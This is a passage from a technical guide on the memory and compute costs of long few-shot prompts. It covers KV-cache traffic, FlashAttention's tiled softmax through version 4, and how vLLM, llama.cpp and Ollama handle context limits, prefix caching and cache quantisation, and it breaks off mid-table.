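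As the batch grows, the weights' share of the traffic shrinks and the cache takes over. The two are equal when the combined caches are as large as the weights. For a batch of $B$ requests, all of the same length, that happens at

$$n^*=\frac{\text{bytes of weights}}{B\times\text{cache bytes per token}}$$

For Llama-3-70B and a single request, this is 140 GB divided by 327,680 bytes, or about 427,000 tokens. Doubling the batch halves the crossover length. Singh's values, all with 16-bit weights and caches, are:

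| Model | 1 request | 8 | 32 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 122,500 | 15,300 | 3,800 | 957 | 479 |
| Llama-3-70B | 427,200 | 53,400 | 13,400 | 3,300 | 1,700 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1,570,000 | 196,200 | 49,000 | 12,300 | 6,100 |

With Llama-3-70B and a single request, the meeting prompt and the book prompt are both below the crossover, the book prompt only just. In a batch of eight, the crossover is at 53,400 tokens. The meeting prompt is above it, while a transcript without examples, at 14,400 tokens, is still well below it. Including the examples means that each step reads 367 GB instead of 178 GB, so generating each token takes about twice as long. In a batch of 32, even the transcript without examples is above the crossover.

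A server needs large batches so that each read of the weights serves many prompts. With long prompts, though, reading the caches soon makes up most of the memory traffic, and the caches may not fit in memory at all. The separate caches for eight meeting prompts take 227 GB, not counting the weights.

Prefix caching reduces the memory needed when prompts share the same examples. If eight users ask for summaries of different meetings and each prompt begins with the same five examples, storing the examples' keys and values once reduces the eight caches from 227 GB to about 61 GB in total. But *Read Once, Answer Many* (Zhao and Flanigan, 2026) explains that ordinary software still reads the stored copy separately for each request. The memory traffic per token therefore stays at 227 GB.

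Special attention programs can remove these repeated reads. *Hydragen* (2024) runs the queries of all requests against the shared beginning in one operation, then handles the different endings separately. Zhao and Flanigan put many questions about one document into a single request and use a mask to keep the answers apart. With 64 to 256 questions on documents of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, their method ran CodeLlama-7B 3.7 times as fast as standard serving software on an A100. Every attention head in that model has its own keys and values. On models whose heads share them, the method was only 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast, presumably because there was less cache to read.

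### Measured shares and total waiting time

Qiang and colleagues also measured that attention took 84.7% of the time between two generated tokens for Llama-3.1-8B at 128K tokens, and 97.9% at one million. These shares look high, because cache reads should take only about half the time at Singh's crossover of 122,500 tokens for a model of this size.

The batch size probably explains the difference. If $n^*$ is the crossover length, the cache's share of the traffic is $n/(n+n^*)$. For a single request, this share is 51% at 128K tokens and 89% at a million. For eight requests, it is 89% and 98%, which is much closer to the measurements, and Qiang and colleagues discuss those measurements alongside an example of eight simultaneous requests. Attention should take a smaller part of the time for someone running the same model alone on their own machine, at least up to 128K.

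How much a long prompt matters to a user depends on the length of the answer. Suppose Llama-3-70B writes a 300-token summary of one transcript on a B200 serving no other requests. By the estimates above, prefill takes 1.5 seconds and decode about 5.4. With five examples in the prompt, prefill takes 14 seconds and decode 6.3. The total roughly triples, from about 7 seconds to 20, and nearly all of the increase comes from prefill.

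When a question about a book has a short answer, prefill takes up almost all of the wait. Du and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the answer is a single token, such as a label or a yes or no. The processor never has to reread the cache to continue the answer, so its arithmetic speed is the limit, and batching barely increases the number of requests it can handle. A faster memory connection would barely speed up such a task, but reusing the examples' cache from an earlier request would remove most of the work.

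## What does FlashAttention save, and what does it leave?

FlashAttention computes attention without storing the full table of scores in GPU memory. It also runs several times faster than the standard software because it moves far less data in and out of that memory. The result is the same apart from rounding. FlashAttention doesn't change the number of comparisons between tokens, the size of the KV cache or the model's context window.

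### Attention in tiles

Standard software finishes one step of the attention formula for the whole prompt before it starts the next. FlashAttention instead takes a small piece of the table, called a tile, through all the steps at once. In the order that newer versions use, it works like this:

1. Divide the queries, keys and values into blocks, typically of 64 or 128 tokens.
2. Copy one block of queries from GPU memory to on-chip memory.
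3. Copy one block of keys and its values, and compute the scores between these queries and keys. This tile of scores stays on the chip.
4. For each query, update three things: the largest score so far, the sum of the exponentials so far, and a partial output.
5. Discard the tile and repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next block of keys and values.
6. After the last block, divide each partial output by its sum, write the result to GPU memory, and go on to the next block of queries.

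In Llama-3-70B, a block of 128 queries takes 32 KB, as does each matching block of keys or values. All three fit in the 192 KB of on-chip memory in each of the A100's 108 units. The meeting prompt has 676 query blocks, and pairing each with every key block gives about 457,000 tiles per head. In nearly half of them, every key comes after every query, so the mask would set all the weights to zero and the software can skip the tile. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reports that skipping these tiles makes attention 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as without a mask.

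### A softmax over two tiles

Softmax is the difficult step because it divides by a total over all tokens, including those in tiles the software hasn't reached yet. Large scores are also a problem because exponentiating a score of 89 or more gives infinity in common number formats (Rabe and Staats, 2021, *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*). To avoid this, software first subtracts the largest score from every score, but the largest score may be in the last tile.

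Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, solved this by keeping a running maximum and a running sum, and correcting the sum whenever a larger score turns up. Attention needs the same correction for the partial output. If $m$ is the running maximum, $\ell$ the running sum and $o$ the partial output, a new tile with scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$ changes them to

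$$m'=\max(m,\ \max_j s_j)$$

$$\ell'=e^{m-m'}\,\ell+\sum_j e^{s_j-m'}$$

$$o'=e^{m-m'}\,o+\sum_j e^{s_j-m'}\,v_j$$

Suppose one query has scores of 1, 2, 4 and 3 with four tokens, whose values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. (A real value is a vector, and the same computation applies to each of its numbers.) With two tokens per tile, the steps are:

| | After tile 1 (scores 1 and 2) | After tile 2 (scores 4 and 3) |
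|---|---|---|
| Running maximum | 2 | 4 |
| Correction factor | none | $e^{2-4}=0.1353$ |
| Running sum | 0.3679 + 1 = 1.3679 | 0.1353 × 1.3679 + 1 + 0.3679 = 1.5530 |
| Partial output | 0.3679 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 23.679 | 0.1353 × 23.679 + 1 × 30 + 0.3679 × 40 = 47.920 |

The output is 47.920 divided by 1.5530, or 30.86.

The ordinary method subtracts the maximum, 4, from all four scores at once. The exponentials are 0.0498, 0.1353, 1 and 0.3679, and their sum is again 1.5530. Dividing by this sum gives weights of 0.032, 0.087, 0.644 and 0.237, and the weighted sum of the values is 30.86. The two methods agree because the correction factor replaces the tile's maximum with the overall maximum. The first token contributed $e^{1-2}$ in tile 1, and multiplying by $e^{2-4}$ gives $e^{1-4}$, the same term the ordinary method uses.

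Milakov and Gimelshein prove that this works for any number of scores. They add that the pieces can be combined in any order, which later made it possible to spread the work over many processors.

Before FlashAttention, Rabe and Staats had already used the method to compute attention without storing the table. On a TPU, Google's AI processor, they cut the extra memory for one head and 16,384 tokens from 1 GB to 17 MB. Their program was 8 to 13% slower than the standard one at the longer lengths where they could compare the two. In 2022, Dao and colleagues introduced FlashAttention, which runs all the steps in a single GPU program designed to minimise traffic to GPU memory. This made attention much faster as well.

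### Recomputing scores during training

Training has a second phase, the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model's weights. It needs the attention weights again, so standard software keeps the whole table of them from the forward pass. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the final maximum and sum for each query. In the backward pass it recomputes each tile of scores from the queries and keys.

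Recomputing the attention table during the backward pass takes more arithmetic but less time than reading a stored copy. Few-shot prompting has no backward pass, so this doesn't directly help a user with a long prompt, but it does help developers who train models on long texts.

### Memory and traffic

Beyond the inputs and the output, FlashAttention needs memory that grows linearly with the length of the prompt. For the meeting prompt, it stores a maximum and a sum for every query, which take about 0.7 MB per head, or 44 MB for the 64 heads of a layer. Storing the scores for those heads would take 960 GB. The queries and the output still take about 1.4 GB each per layer.

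Dao and colleagues also counted how many numbers each method moves between GPU memory and the chip. With $N$ tokens, vectors of length $d$ and room for $M$ numbers on the chip, the counts grow in proportion to:

| Method | Accesses to GPU memory |
|---|---|
| Standard attention | $Nd+N^2$ |
| FlashAttention | $N^2d^2/M$ |

The second formula comes from the original order of the loops. The program loads the keys and values in roughly $Nd/M$ blocks, each about as large as the on-chip memory allows. For each block it goes through all the queries, which are $Nd$ numbers, so the total is roughly $N^2d^2/M$.

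If the chip has room for 50,000 numbers (100 KB), $d^2/M$ is about 1/12 for vectors of length 64 and about 1/3 for length 128, the length in Llama-3-70B. These ratios ignore constant factors, but the saving is probably smaller for models with longer vectors. Dao and colleagues measured up to nine times fewer memory accesses. They also proved that no exact attention method can improve on this growth rate for every size of on-chip memory.

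Both formulas contain $N^2$. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, points out that FlashAttention's memory traffic is still quadratic, but with a much smaller constant. Only the memory footprint becomes linear.

Dao and colleagues timed both methods on an A100 with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The figures include the backward pass:

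| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| GPU memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but finished in less than a fifth of the time. In other tests it was up to 7.6 times as fast on GPT-2's attention and used up to 20 times less memory than other exact methods. The gain for a whole model was smaller, since attention is only part of the work. GPT-2 trained about three times as fast as it did with Hugging Face's widely used software, but BERT-large, on texts of only 512 tokens, trained 15% faster than the record at the time. These comparisons are with 2022 software. Most current software already includes FlashAttention or something similar, so switching it on is unlikely to bring another sevenfold gain.

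### Exact and approximate attention

FlashAttention is exact because it computes the full attention formula, so its results differ from those of standard attention only in rounding. Rabe and Staats found differences of at most $1.8\times10^{-7}$ between their method and the standard one. FlashAttention can also be more accurate than standard attention. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, compared 16-bit implementations with a 64-bit reference and measured a typical error of $1.9\times10^{-4}$ for FlashAttention and $3.2\times10^{-4}$ for standard attention. FlashAttention's error was smaller because it keeps the intermediate softmax results in 32 bits.

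Approximate methods change the formula to save arithmetic. Sparse attention skips most pairs of tokens, while low-rank methods replace the score table with the product of much smaller ones. Either can change the model's answer. Before FlashAttention, many researchers considered approximation the main way to handle long texts, but Dao and colleagues note that many of these methods reduced arithmetic without saving any time. They compared several on Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with inputs of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens:

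| Method | Type | Average score | Speed compared with standard attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | exact | 59.3 | 1 |
| FlashAttention | exact | 59.8 | 2.4 times |
| Block-sparse FlashAttention | approximate | 59.6 | 2.8 times |
| Linear Attention | approximate | 59.6 | 2.3 times |
| Linformer | approximate | 54.9 | 2.5 times |
| Reformer | approximate | 57.6 | 1.3 times |

The half-point difference between the two exact methods is presumably noise from separate training runs. At these lengths there was little reason to accept an approximation. Approximation becomes more attractive as texts grow, because the running time of many approximate methods increases only linearly with length. In a separate timing test, some became faster than FlashAttention between 512 and 1,024 tokens.

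Computing attention in tiles also makes it easier to save time by approximating. Block-sparse FlashAttention skips whole tiles according to a fixed pattern, so its running time falls roughly in proportion to the share of tiles it skips. Skipping a tile is exact only if the mask would have set all its weights to zero anyway. *Faster Than Flash*, a recent method for decoding, scans a heavily compressed copy of the cache to find the relevant parts and loads only those. This reduces the memory reads for each token, but the scan can miss relevant parts. Some newer models are trained with sparse attention built in, so they learn to work with it.

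### Versions 2 and 3

The original FlashAttention used only 30 to 50% of the A100's peak speed in the forward pass, while well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80 to 90%. Dao made three changes in version 2:

- The program divides by the running sum once at the end, as in the worked example, instead of after every tile. An A100 does matrix multiplication up to 16 times as fast as other arithmetic, so even a few extra divisions are expensive.
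- Different units of the processor can handle different blocks of queries from the same head. Version 1 gave each head of each sequence to one unit, so a single long prompt with 64 heads would have left 44 of the A100's 108 units idle.
- Within a unit, groups of threads divide up the queries instead of the keys and values, so they no longer have to exchange partial results.

FlashAttention-2 was about twice as fast as the first version and reached up to 230 trillion operations per second on an A100 GPU, or 73% of the GPU's peak.

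The same program reached only 35% of peak speed on the H100. The H100 can move data and multiply matrices in the background while other parts of the chip are busy, but version 2 didn't use this ability. Softmax, which needs exponentials, had also become a problem. Shah and colleagues calculate that the H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. With vectors of length 128, attention needs one exponential for every 512 matrix operations, so the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix work.

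Version 3 therefore has one group of threads compute the softmax for its tile while another multiplies matrices, and then they swap. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 trillion operations per second to between 620 and 640 trillion. With further overlap and other tuning, version 3 reached 740 trillion, 75% of the peak, and ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2.

Version 3 can also use 8-bit numbers, which raised the speed to nearly 1,200 trillion operations per second. The algorithm is still exact in this mode, but the rounding is much coarser. The typical error in the accuracy test was $9.1\times10^{-3}$, almost 50 times as high as with 16 bits, and would have been $2.4\times10^{-2}$ without two techniques that limit the damage from unusually large values.

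### FlashAttention-4 and the uneven growth of hardware

FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia processors that followed the H100's and includes the B200. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* explains that Blackwell replaced the matrix instruction FlashAttention-3 depends on. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the program around a different imbalance. The B200 multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as the H100, but each of its units still computes 16 exponentials per clock cycle and reads on-chip memory at the same rate.

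For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, with vectors of length 128, the minimum times on one unit of the B200 are:

| Work | Operations or data per cycle | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 8,192 operations | 1,024 |
| Exponentials | 16 exponentials | 1,024 |
| Reading on-chip memory | 128 bytes | 768 |

At the H100's rate of 4,096 operations per cycle, the matrix multiplication would take 2,048 cycles. On the B200, the exponentials take as long as all the matrix multiplication, so even faster matrix units would hardly help.

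FlashAttention-4 keeps version 3's method of alternating between two tiles and also reduces the work that softmax requires. Part of this is an emulated exponential. Processors can compute $e^x$ as a power of two, and any power of two splits into a whole and a fractional part:

$$2^x=2^{\lfloor x\rfloor}\cdot 2^{x-\lfloor x\rfloor}$$

The whole part is easy, since computers store numbers with a separate exponent and the program only has to change that. For the fractional part $f$, it uses a polynomial that the ordinary arithmetic units can evaluate. A companion article, also called *FlashAttention-4*, gives the coefficients:

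$$2^f\approx 1+0.6951f+0.2276f^2+0.0771f^3$$

For $f=0.5$ this gives 1.4141, and the true value is 1.4142. The polynomial's largest relative error is about 0.009%, roughly 600 times that of the dedicated hardware. But the program rounds the result to a 16-bit format, which alone can add an error of 0.39%, so the difference in accuracy between the two methods almost disappears. The program uses the polynomial for only 10 to 25% of the exponentials. The polynomial needs extra registers, the small stores that hold the numbers in use, and running out of them would cancel the gain.

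The program also skips most of the corrections to the running results. It applies one only when the maximum has risen so far that the correction factor would exceed 256, a limit that keeps the numbers from growing too large. In the worked example, the maximum rose from 2 to 4, which gives a factor of about 7.4, so FlashAttention-4 would keep subtracting 2. The exponentials in the second tile would then be 7.389 and 2.718, the running sum 11.475 and the partial output 354.08. Dividing the output by the sum still gives 30.86, because skipping the correction leaves both numbers larger by the same factor.

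On a B200, FlashAttention-4 reached 1,613 trillion operations per second, 71% of the chip's peak. In the forward pass it was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's own library, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a program in Triton, a language for writing GPU software. Zadouri and colleagues worked with Nvidia to bring some of the same techniques into cuDNN, and newer versions of the library perform about as well as FlashAttention-4.

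Attention ran seven times as fast with FlashAttention-4 on the B200 as with FlashAttention-2 on the A100. The processors' peak speed also rose sevenfold, from 312 to 2,250 trillion operations per second, so the later versions mostly kept attention from falling behind the hardware.

### What stays the same for the meeting prompt

FlashAttention computes every score that the mask allows, so the arithmetic is as quadratic as before. At the best speeds in the published tests, attention alone would take at least this long in Llama-3-70B:

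| Version and processor | One transcript | Meeting prompt | Book prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2, A100 | 1.2 s | 43 s | 15 minutes |
| Version 3, H100 | 0.4 s | 13 s | 4.6 minutes |
| Version 4, B200 | 0.2 s | 6 s | 2.1 minutes |

These times are for comparing the versions, since a single A100 or H100 couldn't hold this model's weights. The published tests also stopped at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The five examples still multiply the time by 36 in every row.

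The KV cache also stays the same size, 28 GB for the meeting prompt. The smaller Llama-3-8B needs 16 GB for weights and 11 GB for cache, which is too much for a 24 GB graphics card with or without FlashAttention.

FlashAttention also does not extend a model's context window. The original Llama 3 has a window of 8,192 tokens because Meta trained it for that length. FlashAttention could process 86,500 tokens without running out of memory for the attention scores, but the model was not trained on positions that far into a text, so its answers would probably be poor.

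Only further training on longer texts can change this, and FlashAttention made such training faster. Dao and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 small with a window of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, while training with Nvidia's Megatron-LM software took 4.7 days with a window of 1,024. The model with the longer window also predicted text slightly better. FlashAttention has probably helped few-shot prompting most by making it practical to train models that accept long prompts.

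### Decode and several GPUs

FlashAttention saves little during decode, where each step has only one query and the table of scores is a single row. There are also no blocks of queries to spread across the GPU. *Flash-Decoding for long-context inference* (Dao, Haziza and colleagues, 2023) reports that with a single request, FlashAttention used less than 1% of the GPU at this stage.

Flash-Decoding splits the keys and values instead. In the worked example, one unit could process the first tile and another the second, each with its own maximum, sum and partial output. A short final step applies the correction factors and adds the results. On CodeLlama-34B, a model for writing code, this made generation up to 8 times as fast for very long prompts, and attention alone up to 50 times as fast. The processor must still read the whole cache for each token, which takes a B200 at least 3.5 milliseconds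 for the meeting prompt. Engineers are now adapting version 4 for decoding too. For example, Colfax Research's *Optimization diaries* describes how to start computing the scores for the next block before the softmax for the current one has finished.

The same mathematics makes it possible to split one prompt over several GPUs. In Ring Attention, which Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel (2023), in *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, introduced, each GPU holds one stretch of the text. It keeps its queries and passes its keys and values to the next GPU in a ring, while computing attention with the ones it has just received. After a full round, every query has met every key, and the result is exact. On eight A100s, the longest texts on which a model with 7 billion weights could train were:

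| Method | Longest text in tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard attention | 2,000 |
| Memory-efficient attention, such as FlashAttention | 16,000 |
| The same, with the feed-forward network also in blocks | 32,000 |
| Ring Attention | 256,000 |

Ring Attention adds memory and processors but doesn't reduce the total arithmetic. It also needs fast connections, or the GPUs wait for keys and values. Liu and colleagues calculate that each A100 needs a stretch of at least 6,200 tokens with NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, and about 150,000 with InfiniBand, a slower network between machines. Splitting the meeting prompt over eight GPUs gives each about 10,800 tokens, enough for NVLink but far too few for InfiniBand. Models whose heads share keys and values have less to send, so shorter stretches should be enough for them.

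During decoding, the cache is usually divided among GPUs by attention head. In *Efficient Decode Context Parallelism with vLLM for Long Context Workloads*, Lee, Ha and colleagues (2026) point out that adding GPUs stops helping once each one holds a single key-value head. Llama-3-70B has eight key-value heads, so eight GPUs can each hold 3.5 GB of its cache for the meeting prompt, but a ninth would only hold a copy. Dividing the cache by position in the text removes this limit.

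## What do inference libraries make practical on local hardware?

An inference library loads a model's weights, manages the KV cache and generates answers to prompts. Four open-source libraries are common on people's own machines. vLLM and SGLang are servers that handle many requests at once on data-centre or workstation GPUs. llama.cpp also runs on laptops, and on machines where only part of the model fits on the graphics card. Ollama, which began as a layer on top of llama.cpp, adds model downloads and default settings, so a single command can start a model.

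Many features of inference libraries manage the KV cache by allocating it in small pieces, reusing it between requests, moving it to cheaper memory or storing it with fewer bits.

### Default context lengths

A long prompt can fail even when there is enough memory. llama.cpp and Ollama reserve cache for a fixed number of tokens when they load a model, and the default can be far below the model's context window. Ollama's *Context length* lists its defaults, which depend on GPU memory. Docker's *Configuration options* lists the defaults for Model Runner, Docker's tool for running models locally.

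| Software | Default length in tokens | Average transcripts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama, under 24 GiB of GPU memory | 4,000 | 0 |
| Ollama, 24 to 48 GiB | 32,000 | 2 |
| Ollama, 48 GiB or more | 256,000 | 17 |
| Docker Model Runner with llama.cpp | 4,096 | 0 |
| Docker Model Runner with vLLM | the model's maximum | depends on the model |

On a 24 GB card, the five-example meeting prompt is almost three times as long as Ollama's default context length. Ollama's *FAQ* lists a default of 4,096 tokens for every machine, which contradicts the other page and is probably out of date. The command `ollama ps` shows the context length in use.

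An older Debian manual page for llama.cpp's server gives a default context length of 4,096 tokens. According to the August 2026 version, Debian's *llama-server*, the program takes the length from the model file, but an option that is on by default can lower it to as little as 4,096 when the GPU has too little memory. Llama-3.1-8B has a window of 128K tokens, and a full cache takes about 17 GB on top of 16 GB of weights. On a 24 GB card, a user who changes no settings may therefore get a much shorter context than the model supports.

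Software can reject or cut a prompt that is too long. According to a change note in llama.cpp's *Server tests*, the server has returned a proper error code for such prompts since October 2025. Before that, in streaming mode, it returned a success code and put the error message in the body of the reply. Ollama's two pages don't explain what happens to a prompt that exceeds the limit. In a blog post about coding tools, Zehner describes agents that lose context and fail to call tools, and attributes this to the 4,096-token default. The Autodidacts' *How to increase Ollama context length* reports that a text-recognition model gave empty output at the same default, and that the documented environment variable had no effect.

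Two blog posts can't show how common such problems are. In few-shot prompting, an empty reply would at least be easy to notice. If the software instead drops the examples and keeps the question, the model will probably still give a plausible answer, and an evaluator could record a zero-shot score as a few-shot one. It is safest to count the prompt's tokens and set the length explicitly.

### Paged allocation

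Early servers reserved one contiguous block of GPU memory for each request's cache, often large enough for the longest text the model could handle. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 17 GB per request, although a transcript needs only 1.9 GB. An H100 with 64 GB left after loading the weights could hold three requests this way, but the same memory has room for the caches of 33 transcripts.

vLLM introduced PagedAttention, which borrows the idea of virtual memory from operating systems. It divides the cache into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and hands them out as a text grows. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, describe the block table that makes this work. For each request, it records which physical block holds which stretch of the text, so the blocks can be anywhere in memory. When a request ends, its blocks go back to a common pool.

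With paging, a request wastes cache space for at most 15 tokens, all in its last block. Singh cites figures from vLLM's developers, who found that reservations and fragmentation wasted 60 to 80% of cache memory on production workloads. Paging reduced this to under 4%, which let the server run larger batches and raised throughput by a factor of two to four.

Paging helps much less when someone runs one long prompt at a time. The meeting prompt takes 11 GB of cache in Llama-3.1-8B with or without paging, because paging saves memory that other requests would have reserved and not used. Ollama still sets aside the full context length for every parallel request, so four parallel meeting prompts would need 45 GB of cache, even if they all began with the same examples.

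### Chunked prefill

Reading the meeting prompt takes many seconds, and a server that read it all at once would make every other user wait. vLLM therefore splits long prompts into chunks. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, each step has a token budget. The scheduler first includes every request that is generating an answer, then fills the rest of the budget with part of a waiting prompt. Combining the two kinds of work also makes better use of the GPU's arithmetic and memory bandwidth.

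The size of the budget is a compromise between smooth output and speed. vLLM suggests about 2,048 tokens for smooth output, larger values for a faster first token, and more than 8,192 for the highest throughput. The meeting prompt takes at least 43 steps with a budget of 2,048 tokens and at least 11 with 8,192.

For a single user, the more important benefit of chunking is that it shrinks the temporary data from the feed-forward network. In Llama-3.1-8B, this data takes about 5 GB when the whole meeting prompt is processed at once, but about 120 MB with chunks of 2,048 tokens. llama.cpp processes 512 tokens at a time by default, which reduces it to about 30 MB. The total arithmetic stays the same because each chunk still attends to the cache of all earlier ones.

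Chunking can't help if the cache doesn't fit in memory. When vLLM runs out of blocks, it interrupts a request, discards its cache and recomputes it later. For a prompt with five transcripts, vLLM may have to repeat most of the prefill.

### Reusing the examples' cache

In a few-shot evaluation, every prompt usually begins with the same examples. Prefix caching lets the software compute their keys and values once. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes the procedure:

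1. Divide the prompt into blocks.
2. For each full block, compute a hash (a short code that serves as a fingerprint) from the block's tokens and the hash of the block before it.
3. Look up the hashes in order and reuse the stored blocks, up to the first one that is missing.
4. Compute keys and values for the rest of the prompt and store the new full blocks under their own hashes.

Because each hash includes the previous one, a block matches only if everything before it is also identical. Five examples of 14,400 tokens fill exactly 4,500 blocks. If someone corrects a typo at the start of the third example, only the first 1,800 blocks remain usable. The lookup takes about 6 milliseconds for 50,000 tokens with the more secure of vLLM's two hash functions.

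When memory runs short, vLLM evicts the least recently used blocks. Within a finished request, it evicts the last blocks first, because other requests are less likely to share them. This suits few-shot evaluation because each new prompt reuses the examples, so vLLM should evict old test transcripts before the examples.

SGLang stores shared prompt beginnings in a radix tree, where prompts follow the same branch until they differ. It matches prompts token by token and does so by default, according to *Prefix caching*, a guide from the software company Modular. Compared with vLLM's block matching, this reuses at most 15 more tokens per prompt, which doesn't matter when the examples are long. llama.cpp's server also reuses prompt beginnings by default.

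Suppose an evaluation has 500 test items and five fixed examples, and every document has $n$ tokens. Without reuse, the model processes six documents per item, or $3{,}000n$ tokens in all. With reuse, it processes the five examples once and then one document per item:

$$5n+500n=505n$$

That is only 1% more than the $500n$ of a zero-shot evaluation, but attention costs more than this suggests. The mask halves the number of comparisons, so a full prompt of $6n$ tokens needs about $(6n)^2/2=18n^2$. With the examples in the cache, the $n$ tokens of the test document still have to attend to all $5n$ example tokens, and to each other:

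$$5n\cdot n+\frac{n^2}{2}=5.5n^2$$

Reusing the cache removes about 70% of the attention work per item. The remaining work is 11 times the $0.5n^2$ that a zero-shot prompt needs, which is the factor mentioned earlier. In general, according to Singh, if a share $h$ of the prompt is in the cache, the remaining attention work is $1-h^2$ of the original. Here $h$ is 5/6, which leaves 11/36.

For Llama-3-70B at the B200 speed assumed earlier, the prefill times are:

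| | No examples | Five examples, no reuse | Five examples, reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 1.5 s | 14 s | 3.2 s |
| 500 transcripts | 12 minutes | 1.9 hours | 27 minutes |
| One book | 9 s | 164 s | 45 s |
| 500 books | 1.3 hours | 23 hours | 6.3 hours |

Reuse makes few-shot evaluation on transcripts fast enough for most purposes. With books, few-shot evaluation still takes almost five times as long as zero-shot, because attention makes up most of the computation.

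The GPU has to hold the examples' cache for the whole evaluation and read it for every token of the answers. The cache takes 24 GB with Llama-3-70B and 9.4 GB with Llama-3.1-8B. According to the documentation of nm-vllm, a variant of vLLM, prefix caching shortens only the prefill, so it helps little when generating long answers takes most of the time. For the 300-token meeting summary, prefix caching reduces the total time from about 20 seconds to 9.5, and decoding takes two thirds of the remaining time.

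Sharing the stored blocks between users also shortens the wait for the first token. Singh calculates the effect for eight requests of 128,000 tokens each that share the same first 96,000 tokens. Once the shared part is in the cache, the wait drops from 25 seconds to 8.8.

Most of the benefit disappears if the software picks new examples for each test item, such as the ones most similar to it. Fixing the first four examples and varying only the last may help. The model then processes $2n$ new tokens per item, and attention takes $10n^2$, which saves less than fixing all five but much more than fixing none. Shuffling the examples, or putting a date or item number at the top of the prompt, can also prevent reuse.

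Some tools can reuse the cache for text that isn't at the beginning of the prompt. Singh describes CacheBlend, which processes documents separately, joins their caches and then recomputes a small share of the tokens to restore attention between the documents. This could work for examples chosen from a fixed pool, though the result is no longer exact. For Llama-3.1-8B, the caches for a pool of 100 transcripts would take about 190 GB, which is too large for GPU memory but fits on a disk.

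### Main memory and disk

A computer's main memory is much cheaper than GPU memory, and disk is cheaper still, but the GPU reads data from both more slowly. PCIe 5.0, the usual connection, carries about 64 GB per second. According to Singh's figures, a B200 GPU reads its own memory 125 times as fast. Disks typically deliver only a few GB per second.

Whether this matters depends on how often the data moves. Loading the examples' 24 GB from main memory into the GPU takes about 0.4 seconds, while recomputing them takes about 11 seconds. If the cache stayed in main memory and the GPU fetched all 28 GB for every token, a 300-token summary would take more than two minutes. Singh's rule is to use slower memory for caches that are idle between requests, and never for data that the model reads at every step.

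Loading a saved cache from slow storage can take too long to save any time. Yao, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *VeriCache* that a 15 GB cache takes 5 seconds to load from cloud storage at 3 GB per second, which can be as long as computing it from scratch.

llama.cpp supports several arrangements. It can save a request's cache to disk, and by default it keeps up to 8 GiB of old prompt caches in main memory. The five transcripts need slightly more than that in Llama-3.1-8B, so it is worth raising the limit. It can also keep the active cache in main memory, or leave some of the model's layers there for the ordinary processor to compute. (The option names can mislead, because "offload" in llama.cpp means moving work to the GPU.)

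Splitting a model this way allows prompts that would otherwise not fit, but they run much more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B with the meeting prompt needs at least 27 GB. If 23 GB are on a card that reads 1 TB per second and 4 GB are in main memory that the CPU reads at 80 GB per second, the GPU's part takes 23 milliseconds per token and the CPU's part takes 50. The 15% of the data in main memory therefore takes more than two thirds of the time. Ollama advises against such splits when speed matters. The `ollama ps` command shows them, for example as "48%/52% CPU/GPU".

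### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation stores each key and value with fewer bits. In Ollama, an 8-bit cache takes about half the memory of the 16-bit default and usually has no noticeable effect on quality. A 4-bit cache takes about a quarter, with a loss that may become more noticeable in long contexts. According to Ollama, the loss can be larger in models where many query heads share the same keys and values. Both settings require FlashAttention.

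For the book prompt in Llama-3-70B, a 4-bit cache reduces the total memory from 269 GB to 172 GB, so it fits on one B200 instead of two. With an 8-bit cache, the total would still be too large for one.

Going down to 2 bits is harder because there are only four levels. Take the numbers −0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 30. Four evenly spaced levels from −0.5 to 30 are about 10 apart, so the three small numbers all become −0.5. Keys often have a few channels (positions in the vector) with very large values, which cause this problem. KIVI, a 2-bit method that Singh describes, gives each channel of the keys its own scale so that large values in one channel don't affect small values in the others. It also keeps the most recent tokens at full precision.

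### Dropping tokens or reading fewer of them

Eviction methods delete the keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, H2O keeps those that have received the most attention so far, and SnapKV uses the end of the prompt to select which earlier tokens to keep. The model can't recover a deleted passage if a later question depends on it.

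Other methods, such as Quest, keep the whole cache and read only the pages that look relevant to the current token. A page skipped at one step is still available at the next, so skipping pages is less risky than deleting them. These methods save reading time but no memory, so they can't make a larger prompt fit.

Singh compares the main approaches for Llama-3-70B on a B200 with 128,000 tokens of context. The speeds for generating text are calculated upper limits, while the effects on quality come from each method's own developers, on different tests:

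| Method | Cache per request | Speed, 1 request | Speed, 32 requests | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paged 16-bit cache | 41.9 GB | 1 | 1 | reference |
| KVQuant, 3 bits | 7.9 GB | 1.23 times | 3.78 times | perplexity rises by less than 0.1 |
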